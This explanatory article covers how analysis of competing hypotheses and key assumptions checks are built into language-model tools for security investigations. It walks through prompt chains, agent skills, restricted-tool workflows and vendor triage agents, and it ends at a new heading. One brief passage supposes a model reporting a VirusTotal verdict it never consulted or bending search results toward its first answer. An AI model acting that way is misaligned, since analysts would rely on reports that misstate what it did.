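# Structured analytic techniques as language-model workflows for cyber investigations

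## The analytic techniques and the investigations that use them

Structured analytic techniques are fixed procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit so that others can check it. Intelligence agencies developed them for questions on which the evidence is thin and an adversary may be hiding the rest. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a standard handbook, covers twelve of them, from brainstorming to devil's advocacy. The two most relevant here are analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and the key assumptions check. In ACH, the analyst rates every item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the assumptions behind a judgement and asks what follows if each is false. Since 2023, practitioners and researchers have written software that passes the steps of both procedures to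 a language model.

Security teams apply the techniques to two kinds of work, threat intelligence and incident response. Threat intelligence covers who the attackers are, what they want and how they operate. NIST's *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as information that someone has analysed or enriched enough to give context for a decision. IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* pairs an example of data, a list of malicious internet addresses, with an example of intelligence, an assessment of which adversary is likely to target a given organisation and with which attack techniques. A common product of threat intelligence is an attribution, the judgement that a particular group carried out a particular intrusion.

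Incident response starts from the victim's systems. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the analytic part of incident response as working out what happened, how and why, down to the root cause. Many investigations begin with an alarm. Large organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a team of typically two to ten people who watch the network, often around the clock. Their software collects logs from many devices and raises alarms on suspicious patterns. In alert triage, an analyst takes a first look at each alarm and decides whether it points to a real security problem or can be dismissed.

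In both kinds of work, it is easy to settle on an explanation too early, partly because the same trace can have several causes. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms about real activity that has a legitimate explanation. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) includes a real case from a European SOC in which a single internal machine set off 15 alerts and 2,034 logged events in four hours. The activity resembled an intruder probing the network, but the machine was the company's own vulnerability scanner, running on schedule. An analyst who knew this could close the case at once, but it was much harder to resolve without that knowledge.

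Analysts who see many such alarms learn to expect the harmless explanation, and sometimes they are wrong. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A newly bought detection tool found the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

The evidence is also incomplete, and some of it may be false. Logs cover only some machines, and an intruder with enough access can delete them. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose analysts support US state and local governments, recommends ACH in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* for when an incident has hit a member, little context is available and the member needs an answer soon. Attribution adds the problem of deliberate deception. An attacker can borrow another group's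 tools or leave text in another country's language inside a program to mislead the investigator. The speakers in BSides Las Vegas' *Thinking Outside the SOC* (2025), a practitioner talk, counted such deception among the main reasons for bringing the techniques into security.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, developed ACH and described it in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to break a habit that decision analysts call satisficing, in which the analyst picks the answer that seems most likely, checks whether the evidence supports it, and stops if it does. Most of that evidence usually fits other answers too, but the analyst never finds this out. Few people can do better unaided, because most people's working memory can't hold five or more hypotheses while they judge every fact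 against each one. ACH therefore uses a table, with an eight-step procedure for filling it in and reading it.

The first step is to list every possible hypothesis before judging any, preferably with a group of people from different backgrounds. Heuer gives no correct number of hypotheses but thinks more than seven may be unmanageable. When the group trims the list, it has to keep unproven hypotheses, which merely lack evidence in their favour, and drop only disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. Deception is the standard example of an unproven hypothesis worth keeping, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. In 1998 the US intelligence community reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer suggests that whenever analysts are about to write "there is no evidence that", they ask whether they could realistically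 expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true.

In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence. Heuer includes the analyst's own assumptions and deductions, because these often drive the judgement. He also includes the absence of things that should be there if a given hypothesis were true.

The third step, which Heuer considers perhaps the most important, is the hypothesis matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst works along the rows, judging one item of evidence against every hypothesis before moving to the next. The analyst records each judgement as a cell rating of consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or neutral (N), in the notation of *A Tradecraft Primer*. The ratings show each item's diagnosticity, meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. Heuer's example of low diagnosticity is a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but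 does very little to identify the illness.

An invented security case works the same way. Someone has used an employee's account to copy confidential files, and the investigator suspects either the employee or an outsider with stolen credentials.

| Evidence | Employee acted (insider) | Outsider used stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The login used a valid password | C | C |
| The login came from a foreign address while the employee's badge was in use at the office | I | C |
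| The employee had resigned a week earlier | C | N |

Both hypotheses predict the valid password, so it does not help the investigator choose between them, even though it looks like a strong clue. Its diagnosticity depends on which hypotheses are listed. If the investigator adds a third, that an intruder exploited a software flaw to bypass the login page, the valid password becomes evidence against that hypothesis. Heuer also allows a numerical version, in which the analyst estimates for each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. An item with the same probability under every hypothesis does not change the odds between them.

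In step four the analyst rewords hypotheses, adds any that are missing, perhaps merges two that no evidence can tell apart, and moves undiagnostic items to a separate list to keep a record of them. In step five the analyst works down each column instead of across the rows, trying to reject that column's hypothesis. Inconsistent ratings count for far more than consistent ones, because evidence that fits a hypothesis may fit its rivals equally well, while a single solid item that contradicts it can be enough to discard it. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. In the invented case that is the outsider hypothesis, which has no inconsistencies, while the insider hypothesis has one. Heuer calls such a count only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a single letter doesn't show how badly a fact fits.

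In step six the analyst asks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, and what would happen if they were wrong. Here the case against the insider hypothesis rests entirely on the second row. But an employee in the office can route a connection through a server abroad. Once the investigator takes that possibility seriously, the I becomes a C and the two hypotheses are level. Step seven is the report, which should give the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and the reasons for rejecting those that were rejected. In step eight the analyst names the future observations that would change the judgement, so that they are harder to explain away when they arrive.

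Heuer claimed that the procedure improves the odds of a right answer, without guaranteeing one, and that it leaves an audit trail, so colleagues who disagree can find the exact cell where their judgments differ. Researchers have since tested the first claim with human analysts.

### The key assumptions check

ACH includes assumptions in the evidence list and again in step six, but an analyst can only list an assumption after noticing it. The key assumptions check is a procedure for finding those assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check*, a practitioner's reference page, summarises the CIA's version in four steps. First, the analysts write down their current line of analysis where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the line to hold. They challenge each premise, asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Last, they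 cut the list to the premises the judgement needs and note what information would overturn each one.

The CIA's worked example is the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002. Investigators were looking for a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. Examined separately, the parts of that description varied widely in quality. The sniper was very likely male. He may have had military training, but that guess was too weak to rule out untrained suspects. A credible eyewitness had reported the white van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The actual sniper was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The check would not have identified him, but it would have kept investigators from excluding people like him.

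Human analysts do this best in groups. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, following a textbook by Beebe and Pherson, calls for a group that includes outsiders to brainstorm the assumptions and then sort them into supported, uncertain and unsupported. Outsiders help because people who have worked on a question for months share assumptions that none of them would think to mention. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security find the check most useful early on, while they are still deciding, often unconsciously, which sources are relevant and reliable. In incident response, the assumption most worth writing down may be the first one, that the alert is a false positive.

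### Why builders turned to language models

These techniques take time and people. An ACH matrix of five hypotheses and twenty items of evidence has a hundred cells, each needing a separate judgement, and *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends a small team for ACH. A SOC analyst on a night shift may have no team, and some SOCs assess their staff by the number of tickets they close. But the steps are written instructions, which a language model can attempt in seconds.

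A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can answer questions, summarise documents and fill in forms. Developers can constrain its output with a schema, which is a machine-checked definition of the fields the output must contain. A schema for a cell rating might require an evidence number, a hypothesis number, one of the letters C, I or N, and a sentence of justification, and the software rejects anything else. In a multi-step workflow, the software calls the model several times and feeds the result of one call into the next. Scott Roberts's 2025 tool for key assumptions, for instance, cuts a finished report into pieces, has the model list the assumptions in each, and merges the lists. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools, such as log searches, over several steps. It has more freedom than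 the model in a multi-step workflow because it can use what it finds in one search to choose the next.

Saving time on ACH is not purely a gain. Heuer considered its slowness partly a benefit, because it made analysts spend time on hypotheses they would otherwise have dismissed. An analyst who fills in a hundred cells has to think about the unlikely hypotheses at least a little. A model can fill in the same cells in one pass, and a reader cannot tell from the table alone whether those hypotheses received comparable consideration.

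People can apply the techniques superficially too. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's primer, warns that success depends largely on how faithfully analysts use the techniques, which includes reviewing all the evidence in the same systematic way, whatever its value seemed at first. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reviewed a small sample of intelligence products. Those that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest, but some did not make the key assumptions and the logic behind the technique clear.

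A correct verdict doesn't show that the reasons given for it are correct. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time SOC analysts six cases built from their own centre's alarms and asked for a decision and a written explanation for each. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual root cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence was related to how well they explained the cases. The study covered only one small team, but the gap is wide, and grading the decisions alone would not have revealed it.

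So an investigator, human or machine, can complete an ACH matrix, with the hypotheses listed, a letter in every cell and correct totals, without reasoning from it. Reasoning from it means drawing the letters from the evidence and the verdict from the letters. Heuer's own advice makes it hard to tell from the finished table whether this happened. He says that the analyst decides, "not the matrix", and that an analyst who disagrees with the result should go back and add whatever factor the matrix left out. An analyst who does this honestly brings a hidden reason into the open, but one whose mind was already made up is rationalizing, and the finished tables may be identical. The difference appears when the evidence changes, because a verdict that came from the matrix should change if the one or two rows that decided it are reversed.

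## How the techniques are built into software

Builders divide the work between ordinary code and a language model, and this division partly determines how much a reader can learn from a finished matrix about the reasoning behind it. Ordinary code does the same thing on every run, so it can carry out the steps in a fixed order, reject an incomplete matrix and add up the ratings. The language model does the parts that require reading and judgement, and its output can vary between runs. Builders differ widely in which tasks they give to each.

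| Form | What the code or interface fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Nothing | Hypotheses, evidence, ratings and conclusion, and whether to follow the steps at all |
| Prompt chain | The order of the steps, the format of each output, the arithmetic | Hypotheses, evidence and scores |
| Written protocols for an agent | Little beyond the list of approved tools | Nearly everything, including whether its own work follows the protocol |
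| Staged workflow with restricted tools | The order of the steps, the permitted searches, the permitted verdicts | Which searches to run, what the results mean, the verdict |
| Matrix shared with an analyst | Who may change what, the links to sources, the counts | Proposed evidence and first ratings |

### A single prompt

Some early experimenters had the model do the whole analysis. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can’t Do for Intelligence*, written for the national-security site Lawfare, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) asked GPT-4 whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. They put Heuer's eight steps into the prompt. The model's training data ended in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, so they supplied some context on the war.

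The model produced three hypotheses: Russia will use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, it will fight only a conventional war, and it will use nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. It listed arguments, filled in a matrix of which evidence fit which hypothesis, and rated the third most likely. It finished with milestones to watch for, as Heuer's last step requires. Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft and thought it was a reasonable starting point.

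The output has the form of ACH, but its second and third hypotheses overlap. A government that makes nuclear threats while fighting a conventional war fits both, so much of the evidence can't separate them. In Heuer's fourth step, the analyst rewords and merges hypotheses to fix this kind of problem. The prompt included that step, but the model kept the overlapping pair, and no code prevented this. Nothing forced the conclusion to follow from the matrix, either. The trial was one worked example, which the three published so that readers could repeat it, and it did not measure accuracy.

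### A chain of prompts

In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk at a SANS Institute security summit, Roberts (2025) presented a tool that splits analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) into separate calls to a language model. Roberts teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University and co-wrote a textbook on intelligence-driven incident response. He objects that the techniques require time and people and are hard to learn and teach.

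Roberts's tool starts with a question from the user. He tested it by asking who planted the XZ backdoor, malicious code discovered in 2024 in a compression library that many Linux systems use. The first call to the model generates a list of hypotheses. A second set of calls lists evidence for and against each hypothesis, and a third set scores the hypotheses on that evidence. The tool then writes everything to a CSV file for a person to review.

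According to a wiki summary of Roberts's companion blog post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, the tool used GPT-4 and a Python library called Pydantic, which checked that each response had the required fields. GPT-4 scored each pairing of evidence and hypothesis from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for), and the tool totalled the scores for each hypothesis. The analyst could then add evidence and change scores before making the final decision.

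Roberts also built a tool for starbursting, a brainstorming technique that generates who, what, when, where and why questions about a topic. A single call was enough for that, but he considered separate calls essential for ACH because each step builds on the output of the one before. His view comes from building the tools, and the summary reports no side-by-side test of the two designs. Separate calls do have the advantage of producing a list of hypotheses before the model generates any evidence. A program can count the hypotheses, a person can edit them, and the model cannot skip ahead to the conclusion. But the calls are not independent, because the same model handles all of them. If its training data are biased towards one suspect, every stage may be biased the same way.

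The tool also departs from Heuer's procedure in two ways that affect the result. The model generates the evidence instead of retrieving it from logs or reports, so items may be inaccurate or invented, and the reviewer has to check each one. The tool also collects evidence separately for each hypothesis, whereas Heuer's analyst rates each item against all the hypotheses.

Summing the scores can also change the ranking. Suppose hypothesis A has six items at +2 and one at −5, and hypothesis B has three items at +1 and nothing against it. A ranks first, with a total of 7 to B's 3. Heuer's rule, which ranks by inconsistencies, favours B. To follow ACH, the code has to score evidence so that supporting items cannot offset a contradiction.

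### Written protocols for an agent

In a prompt chain, a programmer decides in advance which calls happen and in what order. The alternative is to write the procedure in prose and give it to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can load a "skill", a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task. *Structured Analysis Skill* is a skill that covers 18 analytic techniques, including ACH, the key assumptions check, deception detection and the premortem, in which the analyst imagines that a judgement has turned out wrong and asks why. Starlog's review of the project, *Teaching AI to Think Like a CIA Analyst*, credits the original to the GitHub user blevene and says the system consists entirely of Markdown files, which are plain text with light formatting.

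A user can name a technique or let the agent choose. The agent first looks through the conversation for the problem, any evidence the user has shared and any hint of which technique would suit it. For example, a remark such as "I'm not sure which explanation is right" suggests ACH. The agent then shows the user what it has inferred and asks for corrections.

The agent carries out a single technique in the main conversation, but if the analysis needs several, it hands them to subagents, which are separate model sessions. It runs the subagents in tiers, so that each technique starts after any others whose output it needs. Each subagent reads the protocol for its technique and a blank template, does the work, saves the full result to a file and returns a short summary. This keeps intermediate work from filling up the main session, but a summary can leave out the one cell on which the ranking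 depends, and the main agent will then find it only by opening the file.

The skill requires a source for every claim in every file. A web source needs a link and a retrieval date, and a local file needs line numbers. The agent must attribute web content and never present it as fact. But the rule also accepts "derived via" followed by the name of a technique, so a claim in the final report can cite the ACH matrix, whose cells are the model's own judgements. The reader then has to trace the citations further back to find out whether the claim rests on a log entry or a document.

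After the techniques come three layers of self-correction:

- After each technique, the agent checks that it completed every step and filled every section of the template.
- Before the report, it runs eight checks on the analysis as a whole. They cover such things as unstated assumptions, the balance of the evidence, overconfidence, and anchoring on an early answer, and they end in a quality score from 1 to 5.
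- Before the report becomes final, a person reviews it.

Serious problems in the second layer trigger a repair before the user sees the report. The triggers include a quality score below 3 and evidence that favours one side by more than two to one. The agent then collects more evidence, reruns up to three techniques and rewrites the report. It does this at most once, and any remaining problems go into a file of open issues for the user to address later.

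The evidence rules are instructions in text files, so Starlog's reviewer overstates them by calling them "enforced architecture". The same model that might omit a citation is responsible for checking that none are missing. A short script could do part of this checking more reliably by rejecting any claim without a citation and any citation to a line that doesn't exist. In some investigations the evidence really is lopsided, and the two-to-one trigger could make a clear case look doubtful by telling the model to find more evidence for the weaker side. But a second search is a reasonable precaution against confirmation bias in the first. All of this takes time, and Starlog's reviewer warns users to expect 15 minutes or more even in the abbreviated mode.

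A variant of *Structured Analysis Skill* in huntkit, an investigation toolkit by the GitHub user assafkip, ties the skill to a case folder. The agent reads the case's target profiles, timelines, raw evidence and earlier findings, and saves its analysis in the same folder. It then adds its main conclusions to the findings, with a citation to the analysis. Later runs can therefore build on earlier ones, but they may also treat an earlier conclusion as evidence. Users can trace this if they check the citations. A separate folder holds the scope of the case and its hypotheses. The analysis skill may not change that folder and can only recommend that the user run another command to do so.

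Nous Research's *Oss Forensics*, a skill for the Hermes agent, similarly sets out a seven-phase investigation of tampering with software on GitHub. The investigation includes recovering deleted changes and has a stage for forming and validating hypotheses.

### A staged workflow with restricted tools

An investigation of an alert needs real log data, and a builder may not want a model to run any search it likes on a production system. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, put the searches behind ordinary code and called the model at three points:

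1. The investigator call receives the alert and a statistical overview of the network log. It picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one database query of its own, and must choose keywords for a text search of the other logs.
2. Ordinary code checks and runs the searches. It confines them to the time window, caps the number of rows they return and blocks any command that would alter the data.
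3. The summary call condenses the results and attaches a confidence score.
4. The verdict call reads that summary and answers malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for another round. The code allows two rounds at most.

The test used two half-hour windows of logs from one web server in a public data set. One window contained an attack with scanning and password guessing, and the other was quiet. In both cases the alert was only "Suspicious behaviour". Four small, cheap models investigated each window 100 times each. For comparison, the researchers also ran the verdict prompt with only the alert and the overview, without further searches. The table shows how often each model reached the right verdict.

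| Model | Attack, verdict prompt alone | Attack, full workflow | Quiet, verdict prompt alone | Quiet, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

On the attack, the average rose from zero to about 93%. The zero looks worse than it is, because about two-thirds of those runs ended in a verdict of "uncertain", a sensible response to a two-word alert and some totals. The rest classified the attack as benign. With the full workflow, only 7 of 400 runs classified it as benign, and only 2 of 400 runs on the quiet window raised a false alarm.

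The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the staged structure, because only the full workflow had the log evidence. Any method of delivering that evidence might have helped. Separating the two effects would require testing a single prompt that contains the same search results. Eilertsen and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept on one attack scenario.

The quiet window matters to a SOC because the software saves analysts time only if it can dismiss false alarms. GPT-5-mini caught every attack but never cleared the harmless case. It requested a second round in 98 of 100 quiet runs, and its answer remained uncertain after all of them.

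This workflow has no hypothesis matrix. The published version of the investigator's prompt lists four kinds of attack behaviour to look for and no innocent explanations. The strongest evidence in the sample output is 286 failed logins for one user, all from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The verdict was correct, but a local program that kept retrying an expired password would leave a similar trace, and no step required the model to rate the evidence against that possibility, as a matrix would have.

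The last two calls are also less separate than the workflow diagram suggests. The verdict call receives only the summary, not the search results, and the summary already includes a confidence score. In one run the summary even stated that the verdict should be malicious, and a separate verdict step adds little if the summary already contains the answer.

### A matrix that analyst and model share

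In each of these designs, a person reviews the model's work only at the end. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the analyst and the model work on the same matrix throughout. A model first extracts claims from a set of documents, along with the evidence for them, the assumptions that connect the two and any objections, and links each item to its source passage. This record stays fixed for the rest of the analysis. The analyst works on a separate layer, where the model can propose changes but only a person can accept them.

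To compare two or more claims, the analyst places them side by side and GroundWork retrieves the relevant evidence. The model rates each item as supporting, attacking or neutral for each claim. The ratings form an ACH-style matrix, with the most diagnostic rows at the top. The analyst can overrule any rating or set an item aside to see how much depends on it. The support counts update immediately, and the system flags any earlier model summary as out of date until the model writes a new one.

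In one demonstration, the researchers used five public reports to compare two opposing claims, that the United States can or cannot close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix showed that most of the evidence did not favor either claim. Limited domestic production and dependence on China, for example, are facts about the present that are compatible with both. A summary of the reports could have listed these facts without showing that they fit both claims. In a legal demonstration, setting aside one investigator's report removed half the evidence for a claim about who had caused a shooting. This is Heuer's sixth step, which tests how far a conclusion depends on a few items, and the software reduces it from an afternoon's work to a click.

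Vink and colleagues then showed the system to four professionals, one each from consulting, product development, law and immunology, in guided walkthroughs of about an hour. None worked in intelligence or security, and the study did not measure whether anyone reached better conclusions, so its value lies in their objections. The lawyer pointed out that one Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings, a difference that marking each one "supports" doesn't record. An investigator has the same problem when comparing a log from a compromised machine with one from an intact machine.

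The consultant instead worried that a ready-made structure would take away the understanding that this participant gained from reading and arranging the documents. Heuer saw the same benefit in the slowness of ACH. Vink and colleagues suggest that such systems might build the structure gradually, so that the analyst takes part in the work that leads to understanding. They also acknowledge that GroundWork assumes a fixed collection of documents. That suits a retrospective attribution better than a live incident, in which new logs keep arriving.

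### A schema for the matrix

A matrix that software can check needs a schema, and the schema can be small. The following outline is illustrative and does not come from any of these systems:

```
hypotheses:  a list of { id, statement }
evidence:    a list of { id, observation, source }
ratings:     a list of { evidence_id, hypothesis_id, reason, rating }
             where rating is "C", "I" or "N"
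```

In the invented case of the stolen files, the cell that counted against the employee would look like this:

```
{ evidence_id: "E2",
  hypothesis_id: "H1",
  reason: "The employee's badge was in use at the office during the foreign login.",
  rating: "I" }
```

Beyond the schema's checks, a few lines of code can require exactly one rating for each pairing of evidence and hypothesis (six ratings for three items of evidence and two hypotheses) and reject any rating that refers to evidence not on the list. If the source field holds a file name and line number, code can also confirm that the line exists, but not that it supports the observation or that "I" was the right rating.

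The schema has no field for the verdict, because a model that produced the ratings and the verdict in one pass could fit the ratings to its conclusion. Instead, code can count the inconsistent ratings, and a later call to the model can write up the result. This separation makes such fitting harder, though a model that can guess the answer from the evidence list may still choose ratings that support it.

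The order of the fields matters for a similar reason. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so the written reason can influence the letter only if it comes first.

### What commercial products document

Several large vendors now sell agents that investigate alerts. The public documentation for Google's and Datadog's agents describes a verdict with an explanation and a record of the investigation, but not a table of rival hypotheses.

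Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that labels each alert a true or false positive, gives a confidence level and summarises how it reached its conclusion. An investigation takes about a minute on average and 20 minutes at most. The agent looks up suspicious files and addresses in threat-intelligence databases, reconstructs which program started which, and plans further searches to fill gaps. Analysts can follow these steps on a timeline. But the agent begins with a quick assessment and ends the investigation there if it classifies the alert as low risk. Stopping early is a sensible way to handle thousands of alerts, but it means the agent can accept a harmless explanation before gathering the evidence that might contradict it.

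Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst* marks alerts as benign or suspicious. It shows the main evidence for its conclusion, along with each query it ran, the results and its analysis of them. Customers can write facts about their organisation for the agent to use, with an optional expiry date. An entry about the scheduled vulnerability scanner would help with the European SOC's case. Such an entry is in effect an assumption the customer has approved in advance, and an expiry date limits the damage if it stops being true.

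Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* decides whether an alert is malicious or a false alarm and presents the reasoning and evidence behind each verdict in text and graphs. Microsoft's *Dynamic Threat Detection Agent* runs continuously in the background and raises alerts about activity that other tools missed. Microsoft describes the second agent's investigation as a five-step loop that builds a timeline of activity and tests hypotheses about specific attacks, looking for evidence that refutes them as well as evidence that supports them. This is closer to ACH than giving a verdict with reasons, but an agent can test hypotheses one at a time, whereas ACH rates each item of evidence against all of them.

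Elastic, which makes a widely used log-search platform, has published the instructions it gives an agent when comparing language models. In the first phase, confirmation, the agent checks a suspicious file against VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, then searches the logs for corroborating activity and reaches a verdict. If it confirms the threat, it moves to the response phase, where it opens a case and alerts the person on call. Elastic mentions no hypothesis matrix, and Heuer designed ACH to counter the habit of searching for corroboration. The test intrusion is also always real, so a bias towards confirming threats would do little harm to a model's results.

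Elastic's grading rule is stricter than its playbook. An answer produced without the required searches can score at most 6 out of 10, however plausible it is. This cap applies to a model that reports a VirusTotal verdict without having consulted VirusTotal, but not to one that runs every required search and then interprets the results to favour its initial answer.

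## Generating the hypotheses

A hypothesis matrix can only rank the hypotheses in its columns. If the true explanation is missing, a false one will rank first no matter how carefully the analyst or model rates the evidence.

### What a usable set needs

The hypotheses should exclude one another, so that evidence for one counts against the rest. GPT-4's hypotheses about Russia overlapped. In an intrusion, "a state-backed group did it" and "criminals did it" overlap if the group bought its access from criminals. An investigator who finds that scenario plausible can give it its own column.

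The set should also cover the possibilities, including those that someone hunting for an attacker tends to skip. One is a non-hostile cause, such as a misconfigured server, an administrator's script or an approved security test. Another is deception, in which one group imitates another.

Each hypothesis has to predict something the investigator can check. *Alternative Hypotheses*, a practitioner's guide to threat intelligence, recommends that every alternative explain the same evidence as the main hypothesis and be testable by collecting more. It also warns against treating the best-known actor as the default answer. Vague hypotheses are especially risky in ACH. "An unknown sophisticated actor" is compatible with almost any log entry, so it gets few or no inconsistent ratings and can rank first without specific support. Deception hypotheses also need to be specific. "Someone is imitating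 group X" becomes testable once the investigator adds that an imitator could copy X's published malware but would probably not have access to X's servers.

A benign hypothesis can be on the list and still get too little attention. In the worked example in *AgentSOC* (2026), a framework for automating security operations, a finance employee's account made an unusual login request involving a database server it had never accessed. The model proposed several attack hypotheses and one benign one, a misconfiguration, which scored only 0.21 for lack of supporting evidence. By Heuer's standard, the benign hypothesis was unproven rather than disproved, so it should stay on the list until someone checks the configuration.

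### How a missing hypothesis distorts the scores

*Alternative Hypotheses* includes a short case with a phishing email, a cloud storage link and PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. The candidate explanations are a known espionage group, ordinary criminals using similar methods, and the company's own security testers. The last two rows of this matrix are invented to make the case concrete.

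| Evidence | Espionage group | Ordinary criminals | Approved internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing email linked to a file in cloud storage | C | C | C |
| The file ran a PowerShell script | C | C | C |
| The email named an unannounced internal project | C | I | C |
| Only six people, all in one department, received it | C | I | C |

Suppose the investigator never thinks of the third column, the internal test. The espionage group then has no inconsistencies and the criminals have two, so the matrix points clearly to espionage, and every rating in it is defensible. But the two rows that seemed decisive only rule out the criminals. When the third column is restored, the internal test also has no inconsistencies, and no row distinguishes it from the espionage group.

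The numerical version of ACH goes wrong in the same way. Suppose the investigator considers the hypotheses equally likely at the start, and estimates the probability of seeing all four items as 0.20 for the espionage group, 0.02 for the criminals and 0.20 for the test. With only the first two columns, the espionage group's probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. With all three, it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.20), or 48%. The odds between the espionage group and the criminals are ten to one either way. The 91% was wrong because it was calculated as if one of those two had to be responsible.

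Sometimes a matrix contains a warning that a hypothesis is missing, such as solid evidence that is inconsistent with every listed hypothesis, but this one doesn't. The company's record of approved tests would probably settle the question, but an investigator who has not listed a test as a possibility has little reason to check that record.

### Whether models cover the possibilities

In most incidents, nobody knows all the possible explanations, so nobody can measure what share of them a model found. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. In one, the model receives the effects of disturbing each part of a small network and proposes wiring diagrams that would produce them. The researchers measured what share of the proposals fit the observations and what share of all valid answers the model found.

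The strongest models found nearly every answer when the wiring puzzle was small. On larger versions of two puzzles, with 160 and 125 valid answers, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 fit the observations, but the models found only 58% to 79% of the valid answers and kept repeating earlier ones. A security matrix needs perhaps five hypotheses, not 160, and newer models may do better. The result still matters for review, because checking each proposal against the evidence would not have shown that valid answers were missing.

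If a model strongly prefers certain answers, repeated attempts are an inefficient way to get others. If a hypothesis has probability *p* of appearing in one independent attempt, its chance of appearing at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At *p* = 0.01, twenty attempts give an 18% chance, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. On a harder puzzle about genes, Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts for three models. The share of answers found rose by about 2 percentage points for one model and fell by 1 and 10 points for the others.

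In the same study, asking for answers at each level of complexity in turn helped four of seven models and hurt the other three. For a security incident, a comparable method would require the model to give a hypothesis from each of several categories, such as misconfiguration, approved testing, an insider, criminals, a state-backed group and an imitator. Code can check that the model filled every category, but not that the hypotheses are plausible.

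### One call or several

A builder can ask for all the hypotheses in one call to the model, or make several independent calls and merge the results. A single call tends to give more variety, because the model generates each hypothesis with the earlier ones in its context. Independent calls all start from the same prompt with no record of the others, so they often repeat the same answer.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to school maths problems: independent calls, a single call that returns a list, and successive calls in which the model sees its earlier solutions. Independent calls produced the least varied solutions from all five models tested. With Qwen3-14B, 38% of word sequences were distinct across independent calls, compared with 70% for each of the other methods. Accuracy was 94%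 with independent calls, 92% with a single list and 73% with successive calls.

Medical diagnosis is closer to an investigation because several conditions may fit the same symptoms. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) requested three diagnoses from a small model they had trained to give single answers. When the model listed all three in one call, 99% of the diagnoses were distinct and 67% were correct. When it gave them in three independent calls, both figures were 62%. However, the first diagnosis in the list was right 42% of the time, against 50% for a diagnosis from an independent call. In a version of the model also trained to state its confidence, listing the diagnoses in one call reduced the share that were correct from 65% to 49%.

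Prompting for varied hypotheses can also reduce coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a pilot on matching evidence to entries in a classification scheme. Four plain independent samples covered 73.5% of the correct entries, while two kinds of prompt that required the hypotheses to differ covered 66.4% and 68.2%. The hypotheses from those prompts overlapped less, but each was less accurate.

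Another option is to generate hypotheses with more than one model. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on open-ended requests and found that the model giving the best range of answers varied by request. But splitting the work between the two best models overall made little difference, with a small gain on one set of requests and a small loss on another. They also found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave the most varied set.

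None of these experiments used security incidents. On balance, their results support starting with one call that lists the hypotheses, as Roberts's tool does, and judging which is most likely in a later step. A second call could take the list and propose missing hypotheses, ideally with a person checking the additions.

### Whether analytic techniques improve the set

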